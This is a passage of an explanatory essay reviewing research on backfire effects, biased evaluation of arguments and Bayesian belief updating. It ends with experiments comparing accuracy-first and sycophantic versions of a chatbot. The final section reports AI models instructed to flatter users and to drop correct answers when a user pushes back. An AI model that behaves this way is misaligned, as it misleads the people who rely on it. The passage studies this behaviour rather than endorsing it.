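|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.50 | 36% | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 0.80 | 24% | 50% |
| 0.25 points | 0.94 | 8% | 50% |

The correction is equally effective in every row. On a real scale, many people tick the same box twice, so fewer appear to move, but the problem is the same. In the gun-control experiment, 19% of the opponents who saw no graphs supported stricter laws less than two weeks after opposing them. Some of them may really have changed their minds in the days after the Orlando shooting. But if they had just read evidence against gun control, every one of them would have looked like a case of backfire.

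Noise also distorts results more at the ends of a scale. People who give an unusually low first answer are more likely than others to have made a downward error, and they probably won't repeat it, so their second answers tend to be higher. This is called regression to the mean. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrate it with simulated answers from 30 people, in which a correction moves everyone down by 2.5 points. When the question's reliability is 0.40, some of the people who started low still appear to have moved up. This is less likely at 0.85. The review also describes a real experiment in which 315 adults answered questions about vaccines before and after reading corrective information, information about diseases or an unrelated text. The people who liked vaccines most at the start, and so had very little room to become more favorable, seemed to backfire. The researchers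 attributed this to regression to the mean.

### An experiment with the right comparison

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, examined how much of the apparent backfire in such studies is noise. They ran two nearly identical experiments with Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first experiment, 388 people completed both parts, and in the second, 532 did.

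Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. Some of the false claims were about important subjects, such as the claim that the gender pay gap exists because employers pay women less for the same job. Others were obscure, at least to Americans, such as the claim that Marmite is mostly meat. Right after rating each claim, about half the participants learned whether it was true and read a short explanation that named a reputable source. The rest got no feedback. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again. The second experiment is stronger because it assigned people to the groups at random, whereas the first recruited the groups at different times.

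A rise in belief of at least two points counted as a backfire. A one-point rise means little, because someone whose belief lies between 7 and 8 might round down on one day and up on another. In the first experiment, belief in a corrected claim rose by at least two points 12.65% of the time on average, compared with 24.03% without a correction. The second experiment gave similar rates of 14.05% and 24.82%. (The article prints those last two figures the wrong way round, but the rest of the sentence and the statistical test both show that the uncorrected group had the higher rate.) Corrections therefore roughly halved the number of rises, although the 12.65% alone would suggest that they backfired on an eighth of readers.

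The control group saw the false claims twice without being told they were false, so on average its members believed them slightly more the second time. This is the illusory truth effect again, and it probably made rises in belief more common in that group. Swire-Thompson and colleagues therefore also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the control group's first ratings, which repetition could not have affected. The corrected group still believed the false claims less, by more than one standard deviation in both experiments.

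Belief did not rise significantly more often with a correction than without one for any of the 21 claims. The closest thing to a backfire came in the second experiment, where people who had read a correction of the Marmite claim believed the claim more three weeks later than the control group had at first. This difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of claims tested, and the same comparison in the first experiment showed no backfire.

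In the second experiment, the share of people whose belief rose after a correction ranged from 3% for one claim to 34% for another. To find out why the claims differed, Swire-Thompson and colleagues calculated each claim's test-retest reliability from the control groups and compared it with the claim's backfire rate in the corrected groups. The correlation was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so people seemed to backfire more on less reliable questions. The reliability figures and the backfire rates came from different people, so a few erratic participants can't have produced the link.

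The explanations that theorists had proposed did worse. Claims were no more likely to backfire if people considered them important, to themselves or to society, or had believed them strongly beforehand. In the second experiment, the claims with the weakest initial belief backfired most, which contradicts the theory about threatened worldviews but is what regression to the mean would produce. Unfamiliar claims also had higher backfire rates, as the familiarity theory might predict, but they were mostly the unreliable ones too. Once reliability was taken into account, unfamiliarity explained nothing further in the first experiment and about 7% more of the variation in the second. With only 21 claims, the effects of unfamiliarity and unreliability are hard to separate.

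Even a good question can have low reliability. Many Americans presumably have no view about what is in Marmite, so they guess, and three weeks later they guess again. If so, some of the apparent backfires come from people who had no belief for a correction to strengthen.

### Small groups and many of them

Nyhan and Reifler asked their participants about the false claims only once, after the articles, so measurement errors could not make an individual student's belief appear to rise. But errors and chance differences between people still affect a comparison of two groups, especially when the groups are small. In Sainani and Nuzzo's reanalysis of the 2005 data, students who called themselves liberal or very liberal hardly differed between the two groups, although the regression model predicted the largest benefit for the most liberal. Nearly all of the apparent benefit came from the "somewhat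 liberal" students, whose average belief was 1.4 with the correction and 2.2 without it.

Checking many subgroups makes a false backfire more likely to turn up. If a message has no effect on anyone, a conventional significance test will still show a false backfire in about 2.5% of subgroups and a false benefit in another 2.5%. A researcher who checks 20 independent subgroups therefore has about a 40% chance of finding at least one backfire.

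Guess and Coppock found an apparent backfire of this kind in their own data. In the appendix to their paper, they divided the participants in the gun-control experiment by how important they considered the issue. Among those who thought it unimportant, evidence against gun control moved answers on the four-question scale by 0.23 *towards* gun control, with a standard error of 0.13. This was significant only by a lenient standard, and it was not significant after adjusting for the number of tests. It also doesn't fit theories of backfire, which predict the effect among people who care deeply about an issue. When asked simply whether they supported stricter laws, the same people moved in the direction of the evidence. A researcher who had measured only the scale and looked only at this group could have published the result as a backfire.

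Noise seems to have produced some of the backfires in the published record. In their review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions, which lets some of the errors cancel out. The studies may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that noise was responsible. Because of the finding, Ecker and colleagues used several questions for each outcome when they repeated the vaccine experiment.

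### Ambiguous questions and loyal answers

Larger samples and control groups deal with random errors, but they don't help when the message itself changes how people understand the question. This may have happened with the 2005 statement about Iraq's weapons, which included a clause about hiding or destroying them. If a correction makes people read a statement differently, the two groups are in effect answering different questions, and with enough participants the difference between their answers will be highly significant.

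People may also understand a question but use their answer to show which side they are on. A Republican who resents a correction of a Republican president might protest by ticking "strongly agree" beside the president's claim, without believing it any more than before. The survey would record this as a backfire.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether party loyalty affects answers about the state of the economy. In two nationally representative surveys, they offered some people money for accurate answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both methods reduced the differences between the parties' answers. They conclude that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless something motivates them to do otherwise. Later experiments with such methods have also typically shrunk the gap without closing it.

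It isn't clear how many of these answers are insincere. Paying people may stop them from lying, but it may also make them think harder and remember facts that don't suit their party. *Expressive Survey Responding*, a 2022 review, describes the evidence for insincerity as limited and ambiguous. Two more recent studies suggest that people largely mean what they tell surveys. One surveyed Americans eight times during and after the 2020 presidential election and found that people who said they believed false claims mostly did, according to *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, an announcement from CCPP, a research centre at Northwestern University. In the other, reported by Dolan (2025), the political scientist Matthew Graham found that the parties' different views of the economy after Donald Trump's victory in 2024 may have been sincere.

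Answers given out of loyalty would make backfire look more common than it is, so they can't easily explain why the large experiments failed to find it. But participants may also guess what the researchers hope to see and report that a correction has worked, which would make backfire look rarer than it is. In one experiment that Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe in their review, nearly everyone guessed correctly that the study was about updating memories. Guess and Coppock reply that when researchers deliberately told online participants what they expected to find, the answers changed surprisingly little. Guess and Coppock's own participants also had little reason to think there was a right answer about gun control.

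### What "rare" can mean

Corrections and opposing arguments rarely move a group's average belief away from the conclusion they support, even when the group consists of people who disagree with it. When researchers follow individuals, belief in a false claim rises less often after a correction than without one.

Neither claim gives the percentage of people who backfire, but the experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues set a rough upper limit on how often a correction causes someone's belief to rise by two points or more. Rises that large followed a correction about 13% of the time, so corrections can't have caused them more often than that. The true figure is probably far lower, since the control group had about twice as many rises without seeing a correction. It may still be above zero, and the limit doesn't cover people whose belief a correction strengthened only slightly.

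The finding that backfire is rare also applies only to the kinds of people and situations that researchers have tested. Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek out committed conspiracy theorists, and their participants were somewhat more educated and liberal than Americans in general. The delays were also short. Swire-Thompson and colleagues waited three weeks. Guess and Coppock questioned people again at least ten days after two of their experiments and found that the effects had shrunk but not reversed.

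The group average is mostly the right measure for Step 1 of the argument, because a company deciding whether its chatbot should correct users is setting a rule for millions of people and can't tell in advance for which of them, if any, a correction would backfire. If researchers ever identified such people, the company could treat them differently.

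## Why a message can be rated poorly and still change minds

Step 2 of the argument is that people give lower ratings to messages they disagree with, even when the messages are just as good. This is better supported than the backfire effect, although the two findings became famous together. In the best-known experiments, people marked down evidence against their views and also seemed to end up holding those views more strongly, so researchers thought the low ratings caused the stronger views. Later experiments have kept finding the low ratings, but most have not found that people's views become stronger.

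### The death penalty experiment of 1979

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited college students who believed the death penalty deters murder and others who believed it doesn't. Everyone read about two studies, one with evidence of a deterrent effect and one with evidence against it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, explain that each study came with criticisms of its methods and replies to them. Supporters of the death penalty found the study in favour of deterrence more convincing, and opponents preferred the other one.

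Both groups read the same two studies, so the quality of the studies can't explain why the groups disagreed about them. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, the tendency to rate evidence against your view as weaker than evidence for it. Coppock considers the name misleading because it implies that evidence people rate poorly doesn't change their beliefs. Lord, Ross and Lepper measured biased assimilation only by what people thought of the studies.

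They also reported that supporters had become more supportive and opponents more opposed. But they based this on the students' own judgements of whether their attitudes had become more extreme, not on a comparison of answers from before and after the reading. A student who has just criticised a study might well report feeling surer, even if they would answer a question about the death penalty exactly as before. Taber and Lodge (2006) think that such polarisation is real, but in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* they call this evidence unconvincing. They add that many researchers had looked for polarisation by measuring attitudes directly before and after, and had failed to find it.

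Coppock also objects that the experiment had no comparison group. All the students read the same mixed evidence, so nobody knows what they would have said without it.

### How people find fault with unwelcome arguments

To explain how an unwelcome conclusion lowers an argument's rating, Edwards and Smith proposed that reading an argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument fits those beliefs, people accept it more or less as it stands. If it doesn't, they search their memories for objections, and whatever they find counts against the argument. If Edwards and Smith are right, people should spend longer on arguments they disagree with and have more to say against them.

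Edwards and Smith tested this in two experiments. In the first, 54 students rated short arguments for and against seven policies. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because courts may sentence innocent people to death. The results of both experiments matched the predictions. The explanation doesn't require people to want to protect their views, and Edwards and Smith left open whether such a motive starts the search for objections.

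The political scientists Taber and Lodge found the same pattern with arguments from real campaigners, such as the National Rifle Association. In two experiments, 262 students at Stony Brook University rated four arguments for and four against either gun control or affirmative action. Taber and Lodge edited the arguments to be similar in length and complexity, and the students on average considered the two sides equally strong. The students favoured their own side even though they were told repeatedly to set their feelings aside. The balance of the ratings differed between a policy's firmest opponents and its firmest supporters by between a third and almost half of the scale.

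The students who knew most about politics, or felt most strongly about the issue, generally showed the most bias. They also spent four to seven seconds longer on each argument they disagreed with. In the second experiment, Taber and Lodge asked participants to list their thoughts about some of the arguments, and almost everything they wrote about the opposing ones was critical.

People have long argued about gun control and the death penalty, however, so a student may have considered and rejected an argument years before an experimenter presents it. A low rating might then reflect earlier thought instead of bias. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) therefore chose less heated issues, including fracking, standardised tests in schools and the gold standard. They asked 3,001 Americans to take a side and then rate reasons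 for it, reasons against it, or both, on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants also reported whether they had considered each reason before. Participants rated reasons for their own side higher, even after the researchers accounted for participants' prior knowledge and which reasons were new to them.

This is good evidence for Step 2, because people on both sides rated the same reasons. It also suggests that the disagreement penalty isn't limited to a few bitter political disputes. It doesn't show how large the penalty is for subjects on which most people have no side, such as a date or a dosage.

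### Did anyone's views polarise?

Taber and Lodge also tested for polarisation, more carefully than Lord, Ross and Lepper had. They measured attitudes before and after with six questions, put the answers on a scale from opposition to support, and fitted a line predicting each person's second score from the first. A slope above 1 would mean that people on opposite sides had moved further apart. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, the slope was 1.27. On gun control, the slopes for the most knowledgeable and the most committed participants were also above 1, but statistically significant only by a lenient standard or not at all. People with little knowledge or weak attitudes mostly didn't polarise.

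Coppock accepts what Taber and Lodge found about ratings and counterarguing but not this result. One of his objections concerns a task in which students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable students chose about six from their own side. If they then became more extreme, they may simply have believed what they read. Supporters of gun control who read mostly arguments for it, and opponents who read mostly arguments against it, would move apart even if every argument persuaded everyone a little.

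This objection is convincing for the reading task, but it can't explain the whole result, because the slope of 1.27 comes from the rating task, in which everyone read the same eight arguments instead of choosing which to read.

Coppock's objection to the rating-task result has to rest on the lack of a control group. Everyone rated arguments, so there is no way to tell how the scores would have changed without them. Answering the same six questions a second time might itself change people's answers. Taber and Lodge's figures give some reason to take this seriously, because in three of their four samples the answers to the six questions agreed with each other more closely the second time. If people who lean towards a policy answer more consistently the second time, their total score becomes more extreme, although they may not have changed their minds. Real polarisation would produce the same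 pattern, and only a group that answered twice without reading the arguments could have shown which had happened.

Taber and Lodge offer a reasonable explanation for why many others failed to find polarisation. They think earlier experimenters used arguments too dull to arouse feeling, and measured attitudes with single questions on which committed people had already given the most extreme answer. A convincing test of polarisation would therefore need contentious material as well as random assignment.

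### Why a low rating can be reasonable

Taber and Lodge see the biased ratings as a sign of motivated reasoning. Coppock replies that people could give the same ratings without wanting to defend their views. Someone who sees a thermometer read 50°C in a cool room suspects the thermometer, because a good one would probably show a lower temperature. People may likewise use what they already believe to judge whether a study is good.

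Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how this works. Suppose a person thinks a claim, H, has a 20% chance of being true. Before hearing the result of a new study of H, the person thinks there is a 50% chance that the study is good. Good studies report the truth 90% of the time, and bad ones do so 50% of the time. The study supports H.

If H is true, the chance of that result is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

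If H is false, it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

Bayes' rule then gives the person's new belief in H:

(0.2 × 0.70) ÷ (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.30) = 0.14 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 37%

The person should also reconsider the study. Since they thought H was probably false, they expected a good study to support it only 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of the time, whereas a bad one would do so 50% of the time. The result therefore makes the study look worse:

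(0.5 × 0.26) ÷ 0.38 ≈ 34%

If the same study had found against H, the person would have given it a 60% chance of being good. Because it supports H, they rate it much lower, but it still raises their belief in H from 20% to 37%. Someone who started out 80% sure of H would give the same supportive study a 60% chance of being good and become 90% sure. The doubter's belief therefore rises by 17 percentage points and the believer's by 10, even though the doubter rates the study lower.

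Biased ratings don't lead to polarisation in this example, although Edwards and Smith called polarisation their logical consequence. If the doubter reads one study for H and an independent one against it, the two cancel out and belief in H returns to exactly 20%. The doubter now gives the supportive study a 26% chance of being good and the opposing one 55%, so the ratings are biased in Lord, Ross and Lepper's sense.

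Polarisation would appear if the doubter counted the same prejudice twice. Suppose they mark the two studies at 34% and 60% because of their conclusions, then use those marks to decide how much weight each study deserves. The supportive study alone would still raise their belief in H, though only to 30%, but the two studies together would lower it from 20% to about 13%. The believer would make the opposite mistake, so the two people would move apart after reading the same evidence. Neither study would have backfired, although Coppock treats polarisation and backfire as the same thing. Each study would have moved the reader towards its own conclusion, but the reader would have given too little weight to one of them.

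Taber and Lodge similarly object when citizens distort new evidence until it can only confirm what they already thought. But they have some sympathy for people who trust a carefully considered opinion over a political opponent's latest claim, and they allow that "skepticism" could replace "bias" throughout their article. You can't tell from a low rating alone whether someone has distorted the evidence.

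The example shows only that a reasonable person could rate a message poorly and still learn from it, not that people really follow Bayes' rule. Coppock describes experiments from the 1960s in which people had to guess which of two urns some coloured balls had come from, and they consistently changed their estimates too little. He also warns that the rule can fit almost any result. If the doubter thought that the researchers usually reported the opposite of the truth, a study supporting H should make the doubter believe H less, and the backfire would be consistent with Bayes' rule.

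### Randomly assigned evidence on the death penalty

Guess and Coppock designed the last of their three experiments to correct flaws in the 1979 experiment. Another pair of researchers had kept the original materials, so Guess and Coppock reused the wording and updated details such as the dates of the invented studies, which they changed from 1977 to 2012. From 1,659 people on Mechanical Turk, they invited the 933 who clearly and consistently supported or opposed the death penalty. Of those, 686 took part, according to the later *Errata*, which corrects the original figure of 683.

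Each person read two reports, which either compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty or compared crime before and after states adopted it. A report could suggest that the penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data were inconclusive. Lord, Ross and Lepper had given everyone one report on each side. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to that pair or to one of five others, such as two reports on the same side. The table shows their estimates of how far answers moved, on scales from 1 to 7, for each step away from a balanced pair. A pair with one report on a side and one inconclusive report is one step away, and a pair with two reports on the same side is two steps away. Standard errors are in parentheses.

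| Who read what | Belief that the penalty reduces crime | Support for the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, each step towards deterrence | +0.12 (0.10) | +0.01 (0.09) |
| Supporters, each step against deterrence | −0.36 (0.10) | −0.33 (0.08) |
| Opponents, each step towards deterrence | +0.31 (0.09) | +0.07 (0.06) |
| Opponents, each step against deterrence | −0.20 (0.09) | −0.04 (0.05) |

All eight estimates are in the direction of the evidence, although several are too small to distinguish from zero. Unwelcome reports moved beliefs more than welcome ones did, among both supporters and opponents. If people had given less weight to the reports they disliked, welcome reports should have moved them more. The larger effect of unwelcome reports may partly reflect the limits of the scale, since supporters had more room to move down than up and opponents had more room to move up.

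The balanced pair, with one report on each side, comes closest to repeating the original experiment. People who read it believed more in deterrence than people who read two inconclusive reports, by 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents. Polarisation would have made opponents believe in it less. The comparison isn't ideal, because an opponent could reasonably take an inconclusive report as a sign that the penalty doesn't work. Guess and Coppock followed the original design and did not include a group that read nothing, so this experiment can't test backfire as directly as their experiments on gun control and the minimum wage.

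The reports were also fairly dry, and Taber and Lodge could argue that a summary of crime statistics doesn't arouse partisan feeling.

### Ratings and beliefs in the same experiment

In *Assessing Civic Competence Against The Normative Benchmark Of Considered Opinions* (2017), Jin Woo Kim met most of these objections with an experiment about the Affordable Care Act, the health care law that Barack Obama signed in 2010. Kim chose the law because it was one of the most divisive issues in American politics. In May 2016, Kim randomly assigned about 1,500 people from Mechanical Turk to read an argument that the law was holding down health costs, an argument that it was driving them up, or an unrelated article about Greek debt. Each argument came in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version of the argument for the law, for instance, participants read that premiums for employers' insurance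 had risen by 3.8% a year since the reform, compared with 8.8% a year under George W. Bush.

Participants rated the strength of the argument and then answered questions about the law. Their ratings followed their politics, as in the earlier experiments, but their beliefs moved with the evidence. On a 100-point scale, the strong argument for the law raised opponents' belief that it controlled costs by 13.7 points, and the strong argument against it lowered supporters' belief by 15.6 points. Attitudes to the law as a whole also moved, by 10.1 points among opponents and 10.9 among supporters. The weak versions moved both groups' beliefs less, so people weren't just accepting whatever they read.

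Kim then used Bayes' rule in reverse to work out how much force each argument must have had. Force means how many times more likely the evidence would be if the argument's conclusion were true than if it were false. In the example about H, the supportive study has a force of 0.70 ÷ 0.30, or about 2.3. Kim's strong arguments had a force between 1.66 and 1.88, and the weak ones between 1.40 and 1.50. Force hardly differed between supporters and opponents, and if anything was slightly greater for people who disagreed with the argument. So although the two sides rated the same argument very differently, they drew about the same amount of information from it, as the reasonable doubter does, unlike the one who counts prejudice twice.

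Those figures depend on treating survey answers as probabilities, which may be generous. But the comparison with people who had read about Greece doesn't depend on that assumption, and it is enough to show that people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion.

Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found a similar result with 124 students in San Diego and six issues, including abortion, school uniforms and climate change. For three of the issues, chosen at random, each student read and rated six arguments, which were all in favour of a policy, all against it or evenly divided. They read nothing about the other three issues. The more extreme a student's opinion, the more biased their ratings were. Yet one-sided arguments shifted opinions in the direction argued for, whatever the student had thought before, and mixed arguments did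 not change average opinion.

However, students with strong convictions hardly moved, compared with how their answers changed on issues they had read nothing about. This is resistance rather than backfire, but it conflicts with Kim's finding that people with strong attitudes also adjusted their beliefs. Few people in a sample of 124 hold the strongest convictions, so the smaller experiment is a weaker guide. The students' opinions also moved further towards arguments they had rated highly, so ratings do contain some information about persuasion, even though people mark down the other side. The direction of influence is unclear, because a student might rate an argument highly after being persuaded by it.

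Stanley and colleagues' experiment supports biased ratings much better than it supports polarisation. Most participants kept their original position whichever reasons they had read, but a person can keep a position while becoming much less sure of it. In many cases, those who kept their position became more confident after reading reasons for both sides. That may be because people who switched sides were left out of the average. Suppose the reasons make half of the participants more confident and half less confident, by equal amounts, and some of the less confident ones switch sides. Average confidence among the rest will go up, even though the reasons had no effect on average. The experiment also had no comparison group that gave its position twice without reading any reasons.

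### Theories in which dislike spreads to belief

Political scientists had reasons to expect that disliking a message would strengthen people's belief in the view it attacked. Guess and Coppock describe several theories that predict or allow for backfire, each through a different mechanism.

In John Zaller's theory, people hold considerations for and against a policy rather than a finished opinion, and they answer a survey question from whichever considerations come to mind. An argument for gun control might remind a well-informed opponent of several reasons to oppose it. If those reasons outnumber the ones in the argument, the opponent's next answer will be more hostile to gun control than it would have been without the argument.

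Lodge and Taber give feelings a larger role. They think people like or dislike every politician, group and issue they know, and that this feeling comes before any conscious thought. An unpleasant message causes bad feelings, which can spread to the policy it recommends. These feelings can also lead people to look for reasons to keep their existing views.

Dan Kahan, a law professor, explains resistance to facts by people's loyalty to their groups. Someone who accepts an awkward fact about climate change may lose standing among friends who deny it, and will gain almost nothing, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. Resisting the fact can therefore be sensible, and people may defend their group's position more firmly when scientific evidence threatens it.

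Coppock's main reply is that the predicted backfire keeps failing to appear in experiments. The results from Kim and Bardolph and Coulson also support his suspicion that the theories wrongly equate disliking a message with resisting it, since people in both experiments criticised arguments that were changing their minds. But these results count against only part of each theory. Guess and Coppock concede that all of the theories are consistent with either the presence or the absence of backfire. For example, Zaller's well-informed opponent may think of two objections to an argument that contains four good points, and end up a little more favourable to gun control.

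In the exchange published by Coppock and colleagues, critics of Coppock's book discussed, without comment from him, how far theories of motivated reasoning had ever predicted backfire. Andrew Little thought the book's case for linking the two rested mostly on "Taber and Lodge said so". Diana Mutz had assumed that motivated reasoning would leave people's views unchanged rather than push them in the opposite direction. James Druckman, however, recalled that some political psychologists had argued quite strongly for backfire, Kahan perhaps most of all.

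### How far an unwelcome argument moves people

Coppock's preferred example is a *Wall Street Journal* article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president. Paul proposed replacing the tax code with a flat tax of 14.5%, and called the tax authorities a "rogue agency". Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned some people to read the article, and asked everyone to rate their support for a flat tax from 1 to 7. They ran the experiment with 860 people from Mechanical Turk and with 518 policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers.

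In the Mechanical Turk sample, the article raised support for the flat tax by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In the sample of professionals, the increases were 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, though the last figure is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Democrats moved in the same direction as Republicans even though they supported the flat tax much less to begin with and the article was by a Republican candidate. Because the comparison groups readers by party and not by their opinion of the article, it is evidence about people who disagree with a message rather than people who dislike it.

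The Democrats moved only about half as far as the Republicans. Coppock regards such differences as minor and describes the two parties as moving in parallel. John Sides asked in the discussion whether the parties are really moving in parallel when one moves two or three times as far as the other, or whether motivated reasoning is holding the slower one back. Motivated reasoning may explain the gap here, but Republicans may also have trusted Paul more, or the article may have relied on points that mattered more to them.

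Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among the Republicans from Mechanical Turk and 58% among the Democrats. For the professionals, less than half remained. These effects are large for the field. Coppock puts the typical effect of an article, video or summary of research at around five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and says a third to a half of it remains after ten days. In the one experiment where he asked again after 30 days, the effect had not shrunk further since day ten.

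People could easily miss such a small change in themselves. Someone who moves from 20 to 25 on a hundred-point scale still disagrees with the message, and may mainly remember being annoyed by it. That may be why arguments so often feel futile to both sides. It also means that a rating given right after a message, whether a stranger's article or a chatbot's answer, can reflect the annoyance but not the change of mind.

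Persuasion of this kind doesn't bring people to agreement, either. Mutz pointed out that if everyone moves the same distance in the same direction, supporters and opponents stay as far apart as before. Little added that people who read different things might move further apart, even if each responds sensibly to what they read.

### Messages about who holds a view

Coppock's claim that people move towards the messages they receive covers facts and arguments. He excludes group cues, which can push people in opposite directions. When people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually come to like it more and Democratic voters less. The Democrats' reaction is a backfire in the ordinary sense of the word, and nobody in the dispute denies that it happens.

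The exception could make Coppock's claim too easy to defend. Most political messages contain both an argument and some hint of who is making it, and Coppock admits that the two can be hard to separate. If he could blame a group cue every time a message backfired, no result would count against him. His experiments partly avoid this problem because he kept messages that contained a cue. For example, Paul's article identified its author as a Republican and still moved Democrats on Mechanical Turk towards a flat tax.

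The critics were more concerned about how often arguments arrive without a strong cue. Eunji Kim, a political scientist at Columbia University, thought most persuasive messages in today's media contain a strong cue. Sides suspected that survey experiments give too hopeful a picture, because they make people read arguments they might otherwise never see. He shared a chart from the polling company Gallup showing that the two parties had moved apart on many issues. He accepted that gay rights and marijuana legalisation were exceptions, since both parties had become more favourable to them.

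Coppock's own charts also show groups moving together on one issue and apart on another. Support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 groups of Americans that the Pew Research Center tracked, including conservatives and white evangelical Protestants. On abortion, Republicans and Democrats held almost the same views in the 1970s and 1980s but have since moved apart. Trends like these can't settle how people respond to arguments, because the parties may have heard different arguments or followed different leaders. Opponents of abortion may also have become Republicans without changing their views on it.

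A cue doesn't always overwhelm the argument that comes with it. Druckman mentioned a 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand in which arguments persuaded partisans just as well when their own party's leader took the other side. According to Little, cues may also lose influence sooner than arguments do. Once people know where their party stands, hearing it again shouldn't change their views much, but they can always hear a new argument. This seems plausible for old disputes such as gun control, where nearly everyone knows the sides. On a new issue, people may first learn who supports it, and a good argument from someone on the other side could then leave them further from its conclusion than if they had heard no argument.

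## How users rate an AI that disagrees with them

Most of the evidence that people mark down messages that disagree with them comes from written arguments by campaigners, politicians or fictional researchers. A chatbot has no party affiliation, and it replies to what the user has just said. Users might take its objections less personally than a relative's, or they might resent them more because they came for help. Several recent experiments have tested this by giving people AI models that agree or disagree with them.

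### Four versions of one model

Naveed and Fain used four versions of the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told the accuracy-first version to judge the user's claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version affirmed what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic version agreed even when the user was wrong. The default version had no extra instructions.

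In another test, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On ordinary knowledge questions without this pressure, all four scored between 53% and 54.4%, so the instructions had changed how easily the model gave way but hardly affected what it could answer.

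Two hundred Americans then talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The discussions were short, averaging 3.4 exchanges. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 5 how respectfully the AI had treated their viewpoint, how much they trusted its information and reasoning, and how satisfied they were. The accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored below both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction.

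People rated the accuracy-first version above the middle of the scale, with averages of 3.66 for respect, 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust. But the default averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, so a company that trains a model on comparisons between answers would still record the accuracy-first version as the loser.

### What happened to people's opinions

The ratings differed clearly between the versions, but the opinions did not. The table gives the share of discussions in which each outcome occurred.

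| Version | Opinion changed | Opinion "strengthened" | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Default | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Naveed and Fain counted an opinion as "strengthened" if it moved away from the neutral point of the scale. This includes people who went from "agree" to "strongly agree", people who began with no view and ended up agreeing, and even people who switched from "agree" to "strongly disagree", since that is further from neutral. The column therefore shows how often opinions became more extreme, which is different from backfire. Still, if disagreement made people hold their original views more strongly, we would expect a high figure for the accuracy-first version, and it had the lowest.

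The rates of change were similar, but people who talked to the accuracy-first version moved about 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than those who talked to the default. Naveed and Fain warn that this needn't mean people moved away from their original views. But if most participants liked the proposals to begin with, which seems plausible for a four-day week, the AI's objections probably persuaded some of them.

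The odds that someone's confidence fell were about five times as high with the accuracy-first version as with the default, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about two to 14). When Naveed and Fain compared all four versions at once and corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the differences in how often confidence fell narrowly missed statistical significance. On average, people's confidence rose by 0.38 points during the discussions, and this rise did not clearly differ between versions.

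With 200 people, each version had only about 50 users and 150 discussions. The 1.6-percentage-point difference in how often opinions changed has a margin of error of roughly 11 points or more either way, so the accuracy-first version could have changed minds noticeably more or less often than the default without the experiment detecting it. Even the nine-point gap in how often opinions strengthened could be due to chance. The rating gaps are much more certain, since the interval for respect runs from about half a point to a full point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people approved less of the accuracy-first version, but weak evidence that it influenced them as much as the default did.

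In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 other people write two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Each person wrote a draft, got at least two rounds of feedback from one version of the AI, and revised the draft without letting the AI rewrite it. People who used the accuracy-first version added an average of about 15 words, compared with seven to nine for the others. But when another AI model graded the final emails from 0 to 5, without being told which feedback each person had received, the scores showed no clear difference in quality. The estimates are compatible with a difference of less than 0.2 points between the accuracy-first version and the default. Frank feedback might help more with harder writing, since these were simple emails and most participants described their English as advanced.

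### Advice about quarrels

A four-day week is a matter of opinion, so a user who disliked the accuracy-first version's objections may have had good reasons. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used cases in which outsiders had already judged who was at fault. Four dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on whether they behaved badly. In all four, the vote went against the person who posted. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being that person and read an AI's reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The disapproving model was told to be critical but polite, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own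 with an endorsing or a disapproving model for eight rounds.

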